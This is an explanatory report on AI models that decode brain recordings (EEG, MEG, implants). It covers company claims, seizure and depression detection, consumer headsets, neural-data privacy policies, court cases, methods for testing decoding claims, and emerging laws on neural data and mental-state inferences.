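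When asked about a person's mood, character or health, a model could recognise the person and repeat anything it learned about them during training. Simple classifiers can often identify which of a few dozen people produced a five-second stretch of EEG, and picking one person out of six is easier. A correct answer therefore might not show what the model could infer from a new person's brain recordings.

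Six people are also too few for a demonstration to prove much. Someone guessing the answer to a yes-or-no question would be right about all six people one time in 64. If a company tried 20 such questions, guessing would produce a perfect score on at least one of them 27% of the time, and the company could build an impressive demonstration around that question. There is no evidence that Sabi did this. Writing the protocol before the test or letting outsiders pick the questions and the recordings would rule it out.

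### Headlines about Meta's typing decoder

Meta's typing research is formally published, so press coverage of it is easier to check against the evidence. The headline of Dolan (2026), *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, is fairly accurate, and Dolan explains in the first paragraph that healthy volunteers memorised and typed the sentences and that the average character error rate was 29% with magnetic scans. If errors were spread evenly across the letters, fewer than one in five five-letter words would be decoded correctly. In practice errors cluster, so more words are correct, and a language model corrects some of the rest.

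The Decoder claimed in a headline that the second version of the system is closing the gap with surgical implants, which is generous. That version had an average word error rate of 39%, compared with 1.6% for the best typist with an implant. The gap has narrowed but is still large enough for a patient to notice immediately.

The headlines are more likely to mislead readers by what they leave out. These results came from a scanner, and the EEG results in the same research were much worse, but "brain activity" suggests something a headband could record. "Decode" also suggests discovering something hidden, when the volunteers were typing the sentences on a keyboard. New Atlas goes further in its article on Sabi, which describes the hat as "simply reading your thoughts" and gives no error rate.

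### Companies that build EEG foundation models

Several companies now train foundation models on archives much larger than any that academic groups have described. The table compares them with REVE, the largest published academic model. The hours per person are calculated from the reported totals.

| Model's developer | Reported training data | Hours per person | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piramidal | Nearly a million hours from thousands of patients | Roughly 100 or more | Finding seizures in intensive care |
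| Hemispheric | Over 250,000 hours from over 100,000 people | About 2.5 | Measuring psychiatric and neurological conditions |
| Sabi | About 100,000 hours from 100 volunteers | About 1,000 | Turning thoughts into text |
| REVE team | 61,415 hours from 24,274 people | About 2.5 | Research |

The number of hours recorded per person affects what a model could plausibly learn. Learning to decode words takes many hours from each person, which Sabi says it has. Learning to infer traits such as a diagnosis takes data from many people, and Hemispheric's archive covers more people than any public benchmark.

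#### Piramidal

Piramidal's data come mostly from hospital care. The American Hospital Association briefing *4 Takeaways on Cleveland Clinic's New AI Co-Pilot for Brain ICU Care* lists the sources as public EEG datasets and private recordings from the Cleveland Clinic and other partners. It also wrongly calls Piramidal's system the world's first AI model to read brainwaves. BIOT and LaBraM came out earlier.

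The *Harvard Electroencephalography Database* holds more than 280,000 recordings from over 108,000 patients at four hospitals, with names removed, for use in AI research. Nothing on record ties it to Piramidal, but it shows how recordings that doctors made to treat patients can become training data. Few of these patients, who came in with seizures or head injuries, are likely to have expected their recordings to be used to train a foundation model.

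Piramidal has the most specific evidence for its product of any of these companies. Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real-Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* (2026) describes how three senior EEG readers and three physicians marked up thousands of hours of the clinic's recordings. Piramidal's model, pretrained on public data, was then fine-tuned on recordings from the clinic and tested on past recordings from the same clinic. It caught about 90% of seizures (its sensitivity) and had what the article calls 90% specificity.

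The second figure, given as specificity, is actually precision. Specificity is the share of seizure-free stretches that the model correctly does not flag, but the article explains its figure as nine in ten flagged events being real seizures. Precision depends on how common seizures are. Suppose the test recordings contained 100 seizures, and the model caught 90 and raised 10 false alarms. On a ward where seizures are ten times rarer, the same number of hours would contain 10 seizures. The model would catch nine and still raise 10 false alarms, so fewer than half of its alerts would be real. The clinic plans to offer the monitoring at every inpatient bed in a new building outside the epilepsy unit, where seizures should be rarer than among the patients that doctors now choose to monitor.

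Both figures apply only to seizures. In April 2026 the clinic was still testing the model on other abnormal patterns and expected approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within months. According to VentureBeat's *How Piramidal is using AI to decode the human brain*, the founders regard intensive care as only the start. Success with seizures would be weak support for more ambitious uses, because neurologists can mark where a seizure begins in a recording, but nobody can do that for a mood.

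#### Hemispheric

Hemispheric, a company in Tel Aviv, is aiming at those harder targets, which it says include depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, schizophrenia, mild brain injury and Alzheimer's disease. Its model, Descartes, has 6 billion parameters, nearly 90 times as many as the standard REVE. *A Face ID pioneer's NeuroAI startup raises $52M* (Dina, 2026) describes a 15-minute test in which patients do tasks on a phone while a dry EEG headset records their brain activity. The model then produces numbers for a doctor. The company wants the test to become as routine as a blood draw.

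The company collected its own data instead of buying hospital archives. It spent six years building laboratories to do this, according to HIT Consultant, a health technology news site. The Israeli business site CTech reports that the recordings came through the company's global research network and that the company doesn't sell access to them.

This dataset of 100,000 people, recorded in a consistent way, could settle questions that the public depression benchmarks can't. Those benchmarks have between 53 and 122 people each, and model scores on them range from near perfect to no predictive ability. But a large dataset doesn't guarantee an accurate model. The winning mental-health model in the 2025 competition was trained on recordings from thousands of young people and barely beat guessing the average, and making models bigger has had little consistent effect on accuracy.

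Descartes was trained on behaviour during phone tasks as well as on EEG. Depression and dementia can both slow people's responses, so a model could get much of its accuracy from how quickly a patient taps. That would be fine for a clinic that only wants a good test, but accuracy gained this way would not be evidence of what EEG reveals. Running the same test with the headset switched off would show how much of the accuracy depends on EEG.

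#### Alljoined

Alljoined, the company behind the image decoder ENIGMA, has published a paper alongside its claims, which most companies have not done. *Toward accessible, real-time brain decoding* (2026) reports that recognisable reconstructions of what a new user is looking at "begin to emerge" after 15 minutes of calibration, and mentions clinical communication and consumer electronics as uses. The wording is careful, but benchmark results usually rely on repeated views of each picture, which neither use would provide.

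### Headsets, earbuds and attention monitors

*The State of NeuroTech 2026* (Sychikova and Didur, 2026) surveys 100 companies and puts consumer sleep and neurofeedback devices in their own category, which includes headphones, earbuds and sleep headbands. Neurofeedback means showing people a live measure of their brain activity so that they can try to change it. Scientific American reports that companies sell real-time scores for states such as focus, tiredness and anxiety, to help people meditate, train or work better. Accurate sales figures are hard to find, but many thousands of enthusiasts use such headsets. In 2023, Apple patented a design for EEG sensors in its wireless earphones.

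Of these scores, those for sleep have the best support. Arnal and colleagues (2020) compared the Dreem headband with a full sleep laboratory in 25 people. The headband's automatic scoring agreed with the experts' consensus 83.5% of the time, compared with 86.4% for individual human scorers. Employees of the manufacturer took part in the study, but others can check the standard it used. Drowsiness scores have some support from benchmarks, mostly in tests of about 20 people. Focus and anxiety scores have much less, partly because it is hard to say what the correct score would be. The benchmark label closest to focus is whether a person was doing mental arithmetic.

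Neurable, a Boston company that sells EEG headphones, credits AI with making the recordings usable. Its chief executive, Ramses Alcaide, told a magazine that EEG "doesn't suck as much as it used to". Cleaner signals would help any decoder, but they wouldn't show that a particular pattern means the wearer is concentrating.

Regulators do check some wearable devices, but for narrower claims. BioWorld reported in January 2026 that the FDA had cleared earbuds from the company Naox to record EEG at home and in clinics. Epitel's wireless EEG has four sensors and stays on the patient for 30 days at most. Under its FDA labelling, the device monitors patients but does not diagnose them, as Dina reports in *Only 27% of US hospitals can run an EEG. Epitel raised $26m* (2026). A cleared seizure detector from Ceribell was tested in a study against performance criteria set in advance. According to Innolitics'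 summary of its labelling, alerts can lag a seizure by several minutes and the software offers no diagnostic conclusion. Makers of focus scores don't have to go through this process and can make much bolder claims.

Schools and workplaces have tried these devices too. In 2019 a primary school in Jinhua, in eastern China, had its pupils wear headbands from the company BrainCo. A light on the forehead showed how attentive each child was supposed to be, and the scores went to the teacher. The school suspended the trial after a public outcry, The Guardian reported at the time. The Australian company SmartCap sells a band that fits inside a hat and estimates how well a truck driver or miner can resist sleep.

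The case for detecting drowsiness in drivers is much stronger than the case for measuring attention in classrooms. Falling asleep changes the EEG of nearly everyone in similar ways, and a false alarm leads a driver to take a short break. Attention in a classroom has no agreed marker. A child who is bored by an easy lesson and one who is lost in a hard one may both look inattentive, and fidgeting adds muscle noise to the recording. An institution's decision to buy either kind of product is not evidence that it is accurate, and an institution that acts on the scores may never find out how often they are wrong.

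### What thirty companies' policies allow

A company that can infer little from a recording today can keep it and try again later with a better model. In 2024 the Neurorights Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for legal protection of brain data, reviewed the user agreements of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology directly to consumers. *Mental privacy*, by Szoszkiewicz and Yuste, summarises the method and findings. Yuste chairs the foundation.

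The reviewers compared each company's documents with six international privacy frameworks in five areas: access to information, data collection and storage, data sharing, users' rights, and security. All 30 companies took possession of the user's neural data, and 29 kept what the review describes as unfettered rights to access it. Most explicitly allowed sharing with third parties, often in vague terms. Some privacy policies never mentioned neural data. Users' rights to withdraw consent, see their data or have it deleted were inconsistent, and many companies made no specific commitment to encrypt data or tell users about a breach.

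The review is good evidence of what the companies have reserved the right to do, but not of what they actually do. A company whose policy permits selling recordings may never have sold one, and a company with an excellent policy may ignore it. The review also faults every company for failing to explain what can be decoded from the data, which assumes there is agreement on what can be decoded.

Critics of the industry can overstate what these devices infer as much as its marketers do. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste write that consumer devices measuring signals at the scalp can infer "inner language" and sexual orientation, among other things, but attempts to decode imagined words from outside the skull have mostly failed. They cite Tang and colleagues' MRI decoder as capturing the exact wording of stories, when its word error rate was over 90%. They also cite the 175-hour EEG study as evidence of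 what non-invasive devices can reveal, though the volunteer was reading aloud. These overstatements help companies like Sabi by making their claims sound already proven.

In 2018 the neuroethicist Marcello Ienca and colleagues found that most consumer devices lacked secure channels for sharing data, and Ienca told Scientific American in 2025 that this had probably not changed. He and the ethicist Nita Farahany are more concerned about companies combining brain recordings with the other data they hold on a customer. A weak signal of anxiety could improve a guess based on someone's searches and purchases. Combining the data makes it harder to tell what the EEG contributed, and customers have no way to find out.

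### The case against Emotiv in Chile

The best-known court case concerns how a company stored a user's brain recordings. Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator who had championed a 2021 constitutional amendment to protect brain activity, bought a headset from Emotiv, a US company. Emotiv kept his recordings on its own servers, and he could not export them without a paid licence. Girardi argued that this exposed him to risks such as re-identification, hacking and resale of his data. Emotiv replied that users had agreed to its terms and that it anonymised data before using it for research.

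In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Girardi and ordered Emotiv to delete his data. The court held that using his recordings for research needed his specific consent, even if the company had removed his name. It also asked the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

Chile's highest court found that Emotiv had collected Girardi's brain data and kept it on unacceptable terms. The court didn't need to decide what Emotiv could infer from the recordings, and Girardi didn't have to show that it had inferred anything. The ruling is therefore not proof that consumer headsets read minds, although it is sometimes cited that way.

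### Harm on record

Very little harm from inferences drawn from brain data has been documented. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste argue for a precautionary approach, acting on credible risks before the evidence is complete, and they name no one harmed by such an inference. None of the cases below involved a foundation model.

The most serious case is from India, where in 2008 a court in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma, a 24-year-old student, of poisoning her former fiancé and sentenced her to life in prison. Part of the evidence was an EEG test. Investigators read statements about the crime aloud while she sat silently, and software classified her brain activity as a sign that she remembered taking part. No independent study had shown that the test could detect such memories. A higher court later released her on bail. In 2010 India's Supreme Court ruled that the authorities could not impose such tests without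 consent.

Sharma's case shows that an unreliable inference can do damage if a judge believes it. Tang and colleagues raised the same concern about their MRI decoder. The concern applies more to a fluent chatbot that answers questions about someone's brain than to a crude graph, because the chatbot's answers sound more certain.

In a 2019 Wall Street Journal video report, a fifth-grader said his parents punished him for low attention scores from a classroom headband. It is unclear how common such cases are. A driver who loses shifts because of a fatigue score can at least see the headband, but an insurer or advertiser that bought an inference about someone's mental health would have no reason to tell that person.

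## How to test a claimed capability

A judge, an insurer or a customer can do much of the work of checking an inference drawn from brain data without technical skill. Exaggerated claims usually leave out details found in the original study. Asking five questions in this order tends to recover them: what exactly does the system infer, about whom, from which device, after how much calibration, and with whose cooperation?

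A reporter testing a claimed capability should ask what was decoded, from whom, with what device, from how much data per person, and with how much cooperation. Meta's second typing decoder inferred the sentences people were typing. It was tested on nine volunteers whose other recordings had trained it, and each of them cooperated fully and spent ten hours in an MEG scanner. A reporter who can't get an answer to one of the five questions should assume the less impressive answer.

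Some methods adapt to a new user by training on that person's unlabelled recordings, so a company can truthfully say that users do no calibration task even though the method is calibrated to each of them. Carlson, Chavarriaga and colleagues (2025), in *The NERVE-ML (neural engineering reproducibility and validity essentials for machine learning) checklist*, point out that testing such a method shows how well it works after retraining on a person's data, rather than how well it works on a new person.

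### Eight tests and the errors they catch

A clearly defined claim can still be false. Each of these tests checks for one way a model could get a good score for the wrong reason.

| Test | Error it catches |
|---|---|
| Keep people, sessions and sites separate in the training and test data | The model recognises the person, the day's electrode placement or the hospital |
| Replace the recordings with noise, and retrain on shuffled labels | The score comes from timing or from a flaw in the test |
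| Run the language model alone | The text comes from the language prior |
| Tune a simple model on the same data | The large model adds nothing |
| Use only muscle and eye activity as input | The decoder detects movements of the face or eyes |
| Run an untrained copy of the network | The pretraining adds nothing |
| Report the result for every participant | One or two people produce the average |
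| Preregister the analysis, or seal the test data | The developers tried many versions and reported the best |

Testing on people who weren't in the training data matters most when the label never changes within a person. Carlson and colleagues demonstrated this with SEED-V, a set of emotion recordings from 16 people, by giving each person one of five labels at random. A network trained on two of each person's three sessions predicted the label in the remaining session 93.7% of the time. On people outside the training data it scored 20.9%, where guessing gives 20%. A company that sells a personality score could be misled in the same way if it tests the score on returning users. Testing on new people still doesn't show that the results will hold at a new hospital or with a different headset model, and each of those needs its own test.

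Noise used to test a decoder has to match the real input in everything except brain activity. When Jayalath and Parker Jones checked an older word decoder, artificial signals did as well as real MEG only if they preserved the timing of the words. A test using noise without that timing would have wrongly attributed the difference to brain activity. Feeding noise to an already trained decoder is quicker, and it is enough to reveal problems in some systems. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) reports that one earlier EEG-to-text model got identical scores on real EEG and on noise, and that another, GLIM, turned noise into grammatical sentences beginning "He was".

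A language model tested alone needs the same help as the full system for a fair comparison. *EEGHyena2* (2026) gave Llama-2 the same opening words and length limit as an EEG decoder, but no EEG. The decoder did about 1.6 points better on a measure that rewards words in the right order, while Llama-2 did better on several measures of overlapping phrases and similar meaning. A company could therefore have reported a win for its decoder by choosing the measure, even though neither system recovered even 3% of the meaningful words in the true text past the opening words. Jayalath and Parker Jones found a clearer failure, in which adding the older word decoder to a language model raised the word error rate from 73.8% to 77.3%.

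Muscle and eye signals are harder to rule out than most press releases imply. *How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026) cites recordings of people under a paralysing drug, which show that muscles produce most of the scalp signal above 20 cycles per second in an awake person. It also finds that 6 of the 68 channels marked as EEG in KaraOne, a public imagined-speech dataset, record something else, such as eye movements or the heartbeat.

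In one experiment on decoding handwriting, volunteers wrote letters in a row of boxes, so their eye position revealed which letter they were writing. According to *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a single component of the signal, the sideways movement of the eyes, was enough to reach 85.6% accuracy. A decoder trained on the letter L in one word did no better than chance at recognising L in another position, though the hand made the same movement. Blinks can also be enough to identify the music someone is reading, as *EEG Blink Artifacts Can Identify Read Music in Listening and Imagery* (2025) found with musicians reading from a score.

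Zare arranges several of these checks in sequence, and a claim fails at the first one it doesn't pass. The pretrained model has to beat the strongest simple method, by a margin larger than differences between test subjects could plausibly produce. The pretraining archive must not contain the test data or close relatives of it. Finally, the model has to beat an untrained copy of itself, and its score has to collapse when the tester shuffles the labels. BIOT passed the shuffling check but failed to clearly beat its untrained copy. It told Alzheimer's patients from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.836, which fell to 0.503 when the diagnoses were shuffled, but the untrained copy scored 0.835.

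Different tests matter to different people. Comparing a foundation model with a simple model and an untrained copy of itself shows whether the foundation model accounts for the result, which matters to a hospital deciding what to buy. Someone worried about privacy has more reason for concern if the simple model does just as well, because then anyone can run it. A headset that picks up words from tiny jaw movements is also a privacy risk, because whoever owns it learns the words even though it isn't reading thoughts.

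### False alarms in a workforce

Suppose a headset detects depression with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity, meaning it flags 80% of people with depression and clears 80% of people without it. Its balanced accuracy is 80%, compared with a best result of 70% on the largest of the three public depression datasets described earlier. An employer uses the headset to screen 1,000 workers, 50 of whom have depression.

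The headset flags 40 of the 50. It also flags 20% of the other 950, which is 190 people. Of the 230 workers it flags, only 17% are ill, and a manager who treated them all as ill would be wrong about five in six. It also clears 10 people who do have depression. The general formula is

share of flagged people who are ill = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

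where prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the condition.

| Prevalence | 60% sensitivity and specificity | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 4% | 16% |
| 5% | 7% | 17% | 50% |
| 20% | 27% | 50% | 83% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% | 95% |

The bottom row shows a typical study, which recruits about as many patients as healthy people. A company could truthfully report that 80% of the people its headset flagged in such a study were ill, then sell it to an employer, where only 17% of those flagged would be ill because the illness is rarer among employees.

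When a condition is rare, the share of flagged people who actually have it depends much more on specificity than on sensitivity. If 5% of workers have a condition, and a headset catches 80% of cases and clears 80% of healthy workers, about 17% of the workers it flags have the condition. Catching every case would raise that share only to 21%, while clearing 95% of healthy workers would raise it to 46%.

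Testing the flagged workers again would help if the errors were independent. A second test would flag 32 of the 40 ill workers and 38 of the 190 healthy ones, and 46% of the people flagged twice would be ill. But EEG models tend to pick up stable features of a person, so a healthy worker whose alpha rhythm resembles a patient's will probably be flagged again.

### A fair test for a thought-reading product

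Products that answer open questions about what someone was thinking, such as Sabi's BrainLLM, are hard to score because nearly everyone has thought about work, food or a relative in the past hour. A fair test needs a short list of possible answers and a target that the company has no other way of knowing.

Twenty volunteers, none of whom the company has recorded before, each learn four topics: a beach holiday, a dental appointment, a football match and a tax return. In each trial, a volunteer draws a topic card from a shuffled pack out of everyone's sight, scans it into a sealed log, puts it away, waits ten seconds and thinks about the topic for 20 seconds. An independent tester cuts out the 20-second clips, removes names and times, shuffles them and sends them to the company, which has to return one topic per clip. A program compares the answers with the log. If the product only writes free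 text, judges who haven't seen the log pick the topic that best fits each text. The company can calibrate on a separate day with other trials, as long as the tester reports how long calibration took.

The card is a weakness in the test because a decoder could detect the brain's response to the card instead of the thought, as it could in experiments with cued imagined words. According to Carlson and colleagues, Trocellier and colleagues found that a classifier of imagined movements relied mostly on the brain's response to the on-screen instruction. The ten-second wait reduces this problem. Volunteers could also sometimes draw a card and then do mental arithmetic instead of thinking about the topic. If the product names the card just as often in those trials, it isn't detecting the thought.

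With four equally likely topics, a volunteer who guesses on 100 trials should get about 25 right. Luck alone would produce 36 or more correct answers less than 1% of the time, so 36 is a reasonable pass mark. If 20 volunteers take the test, there is still a 17% chance that at least one passes by luck, but only about a 1.5% chance that two or more do. The tester should therefore write down in advance how many volunteers have to pass, and publish all 20 scores.

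A company could more easily make guessing look like a real capability by running only ten trials per person. Getting half the answers right looks impressive when guessing gets a quarter right, but a system that only guesses would get at least five out of ten right for 8% of people. With 20 volunteers, the company would have an 80% chance of finding at least one such person to put in its video.

The test can also fail a product that works. If the product was right 35% of the time, a volunteer doing 100 trials would reach the pass mark slightly less than half the time. With 300 trials the pass mark is 94, and the same product would reach it about 92% of the time. *How large an effect would we have seen?* applies this reasoning to EEG speech decoding, using detection floors (the smallest effect a test could have found) and positive controls (tests that should succeed). Here, a simple positive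 control would be to check that the headset can detect whether a volunteer's eyes are open or closed. If it can't, we can't conclude anything about thoughts from a failure on the four topics.

Passing the test would show that the product can identify which of four known topics a cooperative volunteer is thinking about. To test it on uncooperative people, the tester could ask half the volunteers to think about a different topic from the one on the card and pay them for each wrong answer the product gives.

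### From one trained volunteer to an unwilling stranger

Claims about brain decoding differ in how many people they cover and how much help the decoder needs. The table orders the main findings by how broadly they apply and lists accuracy in a separate column, because broader findings aren't necessarily more accurate.

| Claim | Finding that supports it | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance in one trained volunteer | Words read silently, from EEG | The right word is among ten guesses 6.7 percentage points more often than with shuffled EEG |
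| Above chance in several trained volunteers | Imagined sentences, from implants in three people | 14–33% word error rate with 50 possible words |
| Good enough for one willing person to use every day | Attempted speech, from an implant | 3.5% word error rate or less when copying sentences |
| Works on a new, willing person after a short calibration | The gist of stories, from fMRI | A loose paraphrase after about an hour in the scanner |
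| Above chance in new people without calibration | Mental arithmetic or rest, from EEG | About 67%, where guessing gives 50% |
| Good enough to use on new people without calibration | Sleep stages, from a headband | 83.5% agreement with experts |
| Usable on an unwilling stranger | None for thoughts | Not shown |

A result in one row is weak evidence for the rows below it. T15's speech implant is far more accurate than any classifier of mental arithmetic, but it has 256 electrodes in one man's brain and a decoder trained on his speech. Sabi describes its hat as turning internal speech into text for paying customers, which would require a fourth-row result for imagined words. Csaky and colleagues, using recordings from outside the skull, couldn't get a first-row result for imagined words.

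The last row needs a qualification. An unwilling person can refuse to wear a headset, or wear it and think about something else, but can do neither once a recording exists. Anyone who obtains the recording can stage the person's sleep without their help, and can try to match it against named recordings if they have some. For states and identity, then, a person's cooperation matters only while the recording is being made.

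### Shared leaderboards and reporting standards

Few journalists or buyers can run these tests themselves, so most depend on researchers who run them on many models at once. *Toward OpenEEG-Bench*, by Guetschel, Aristimunha and colleagues, describes a public leaderboard that uses the same preparation, training and scoring for every submitted model. Scores are rescaled so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect result gives 100. Developers had published comparable figures for four of the first five foundation models tested, and all four scored lower on average than those figures. REVE averaged 40 on the nine datasets for which its developers had reported results, compared with the developers' average of 61.

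The gap was largest on some of the tasks closest to mind reading. REVE scored 18 on recognizing nine emotions, while its developers had reported 51. On imagined speech, it scored 4, compared with the 45 they had reported. The two imagined-speech scores may not be comparable, since Guetschel and colleagues list that dataset as having 25 people and 11 classes, while the REVE paper describes 15 people and five phrases.

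For their leaderboard, Guetschel and colleagues trained every model with the same recipe and used a single linear layer to produce the answers. They say they weren't trying to reproduce the published results. Developers tune the recipe to suit their own model, so a low score on the leaderboard doesn't prove that they inflated the scores they published. A leaderboard like this is a good guide to which of two models is better under equal treatment, but a poorer guide to the best either could do.

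*Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* has a leaderboard, EEG-Arena, that keeps each model's own method of preparing the signal. It covers seven kinds of task, but not imagined speech. *EEG-Bench* (2025) covers clinical uses, with 11 tasks and 14 datasets. These benchmarks don't replace sealed test data. Guetschel and colleagues want to drop the four of their ten datasets that researchers can't download freely, so that anyone can check the results. But open datasets also end up in pretraining archives, and REVE's already contains 56 from OpenNeuro, a public repository. It's probably best to use an open set to check the method and a sealed set, recorded later, for the main score.

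Reporting standards set out what a paper should disclose about its tests. Carlson and colleagues' checklist asks authors to state which kind of generalisation they tested, whether the averages used to rescale the data came from the training set alone, and what score chance would give. *From Neurons to Conversation* recommends that speech-implant papers report how far the output depends on the language model and whether people spoke, mouthed or imagined the words. *REFORMS* (2023) is a general checklist for science that uses machine learning. Authors report on their own work, so the answers are only as reliable as the people giving them. According to Carlson and colleagues, about a third of reviewers at the 2019 NeurIPS conference said they found a similar checklist helpful.

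### Dismissing a capability too early

A high average error rate doesn't rule out a privacy risk, because some people are much easier to decode than others and may not know it. In the test of Meta's second typing decoder, the best volunteer's word error rate was little more than half the average. The average is a better guide for a medical device, where the typical user matters most.

Combining predictions from many clips can make a weak classifier much more accurate. If a classifier is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 101 clips is right about 98% of the time. An attacker with a long recording may get much of this gain when inferring identity or a temporary state. The gain is much smaller for a diagnosis, because a classifier that mistakes one person's alpha rhythm for a sign of illness will repeat that error in every clip.

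Conclusions about whole families of models can also go out of date. *Assessing the Capabilities of Large Brainwave Foundation Models* controlled for muscle and eye activity, kept training and test participants separate, and found only marginal gains over conventional networks. By September 2026, foundation models led on most tasks in EEG-Arena. The two teams used different models, baselines and datasets, so the difference between their results doesn't measure progress. To measure that, researchers would have to give old and new decoders the same task, device and sealed test, with the same hours of calibration and number of repetitions, and report results for both the median person and the best one.

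Differences in vocabulary size make it especially hard to compare decoders over time. A decoder with 50 possible words can have a lower error rate than one with 125,000 and still be much less useful. *A Common Measure of Communication for Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) proposes measuring how much information a decoder conveys about the words a user might want to say. If all words were equally likely, a perfect decoder would convey log₂(50), or 5.6 bits, per word with the small vocabulary and 16.9 bits with the large one. Because some words are more common than others, the measure weights them by how often people use them in a given setting, so the ranking of decoders can change with the setting.

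Researchers also disagree about what drives the improvement. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (Banville, Benchetrit and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight public datasets with 498 hours of recordings from 84 people. Accuracy rose without a plateau as the amount of data from each person increased, but adding people helped little. *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding* (2026) cites other work that reached the opposite conclusion, and pooling data from nine typists clearly helped Meta's decoder. The benefit of adding people probably depends on how similar their responses are in a given task. This matters for privacy because a decoder that improves with more people can improve without data from any particular person.

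Extrapolating such trends is risky even when the data are good. The usual formula is

error = c + A × (hours of data)^(−α)

where A and α describe how fast the error falls and c is the floor that no amount of data can get below. The first stage of Meta's second typing decoder got about 50% of characters wrong with 20 hours of recordings and 25% with 90 hours. If the error keeps falling by the same number of points each time the data grow by the same factor, it reaches zero at about 405 hours. If it keeps halving instead, with no floor, it is 12.5% at that point. If there is a floor at 20%, it is about 21%. All three curves pass through both measurements, so someone who wants to forecast the decoder's future needs at least a third measurement, preferably well beyond 90 hours.

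## Which inferences to restrict

Lawmakers can't wait for reliable forecasts, because companies are already collecting and keeping recordings. Most people who want new rules agree that some inferences about the mind need restricting, but they disagree about what the law should control. The law could protect brain recordings as a kind of data, restrict inferences about the mind whatever data they come from, or forbid particular uses. Some researchers fear that broad rules of any kind would block useful science.

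The table lists the main laws and recommendations as of late 2026.

| Instrument | Status | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Amended in 2021 | Brain activity and information drawn from it | Detailed rules, which it leaves to ordinary laws |
| Colorado privacy law | In force since 2024 | Data from measuring the brain or nerves | Data that nobody uses, or means to use, to identify people |
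| California privacy law | In force since January 2025 | Data from measuring the brain or nerves | Anything inferred from other kinds of data |
| Montana genetic privacy law | In force since October 2025 | Data from neurotechnology | Physical effects of brain activity, such as breathing rate and pupil size |
| Connecticut privacy law | In force since July 2026 | Data from measuring the brain and spinal cord | Signals from other nerves |
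| EU AI Act, emotion ban | In force since February 2025 | Inferring emotions at work and in education | Medical and safety uses, and all other settings |
| California AB 1883 | Signed in September 2026, starts in January 2027 | Employers' AI tools that collect neural data or infer emotions | Monitoring without AI, and some federal defence and aerospace work |
| UNESCO Recommendation | Adopted in November 2025 | Neural data, and other data that can reveal mental states | Binding force |
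| European Group on Ethics statement | Published in September 2026 | Advice on neural data, inferences and the systems that process them | Binding force |

### Protecting neural data as a category

Yuste and the Neurorights Foundation want the law to treat recordings of the nervous system as sensitive, whoever collects them. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste argue that brain signals reflect involuntary and subconscious activity, so people can't choose what to leave out of a recording as they can with a diary. Because such a rule applies from the moment of collection, lawmakers don't have to predict what future models will extract from the data. It is also easier to enforce than a limit on inferences, since an inspector can more easily check whether a headband records EEG than what a company's servers infer from it.

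The campaign originally sought new human rights to protect the mind, known as neurorights. Yuste and colleagues, and separately Ienca and Roberto Andorno, called for them in 2017. According to *Neurotechnologies in the AI Act*, later reviews for bodies including the UN Human Rights Council saw no evident need for them, and the Neurorights Foundation has removed the call from its website. Ordinary privacy law has been easier to change. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste report that legislatures have passed such changes unanimously or nearly so.

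US state laws define neural data differently, with odd results. A Colorado company that scores its customers' moods from EEG could argue that the state's law doesn't apply because the company isn't using the recordings to identify anyone. Connecticut's definition covers only data from the brain and spinal cord, so it would probably exclude a wearable that picks up silent speech from nerves and muscles around the jaw, as AlterEgo's does. It would still cover a headband that can't recover any imagined words from EEG.

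Most of these laws rely on consent or on a right to limit how a company uses the data. Szoszkiewicz and Yuste argue that these protections may achieve little. Someone who agrees to let a headset record their morning meditation may also have authorised it to log signs of anxiety later in the day. They suggest treating all neurotechnology as medical devices, which would put consumer recordings under medical rules and make companies support their claims before selling a product. However, the cost could drive harmless devices off the market, such as a headband that plays rain sounds when the wearer is restless.

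The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive practices involving neural data only case by case, and can't directly regulate medical devices. In September 2025, three senators introduced a bill that would require the commission to review how the law should protect such data.

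### Regulating inferences from any sensor

Ienca and Farahany object that laws about raw neural data don't cover what companies do with it. They told Scientific American that a company could still sell a guess about someone's mental health or political allegiance. Such laws also wouldn't cover the same guess made without a brain recording. In *Beyond neural data*, Pintarelli and Oxley point out that heart-rate variability can indicate stress and eye tracking reveals attention. A law limited to neural data would restrict a headband that guesses stress from EEG but not a watch that guesses it from the pulse, even if the watch were more accurate. Pintarelli and Oxley therefore want rules that cover inferences about mental and health states regardless of the data used.

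A rule restricting inferences about mental states is hard to write. A music app that suggests slow songs late at night is inferring something about its user's mood, and few people would want a regulator involved. Pintarelli and Oxley ask for specific criteria for deciding when data collection counts as inferring a mental state, but they don't supply any. Their argument should be judged on its merits, but Oxley also runs the implant company Synchron, which, like other companies that measure the brain, would benefit from a law that didn't single out neural data.

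A rule about inferences also applies only after the data has been collected. A company could store ten years of its customers' EEG without breaking the rule, then lose the archive to a thief or sell it in a bankruptcy. Rules about inferences work better alongside rules about data, which can govern storage while the inference rules govern what anyone sells or acts on.

A law's wording has to cover inaccurate inferences. If it protects "information about a person's mental state", the seller of a worthless anxiety score could argue that the score contains no such information. It should instead cover any score that someone presents or uses as a measure of a mental state.

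UNESCO's recent Recommendation covers neural data and other data that allow inferences about mental states. It advises against non-therapeutic use of neurotechnology in children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns against using it to monitor workers' productivity. Member states adopted the Recommendation, but citizens cannot sue under it. According to the International Brain Initiative's *EBC introduces the Seal of Responsible Neurotechnologies*, the European Brain Council plans a voluntary seal for companies aligned with the Recommendation and was preparing a pilot with a small group of organisations.

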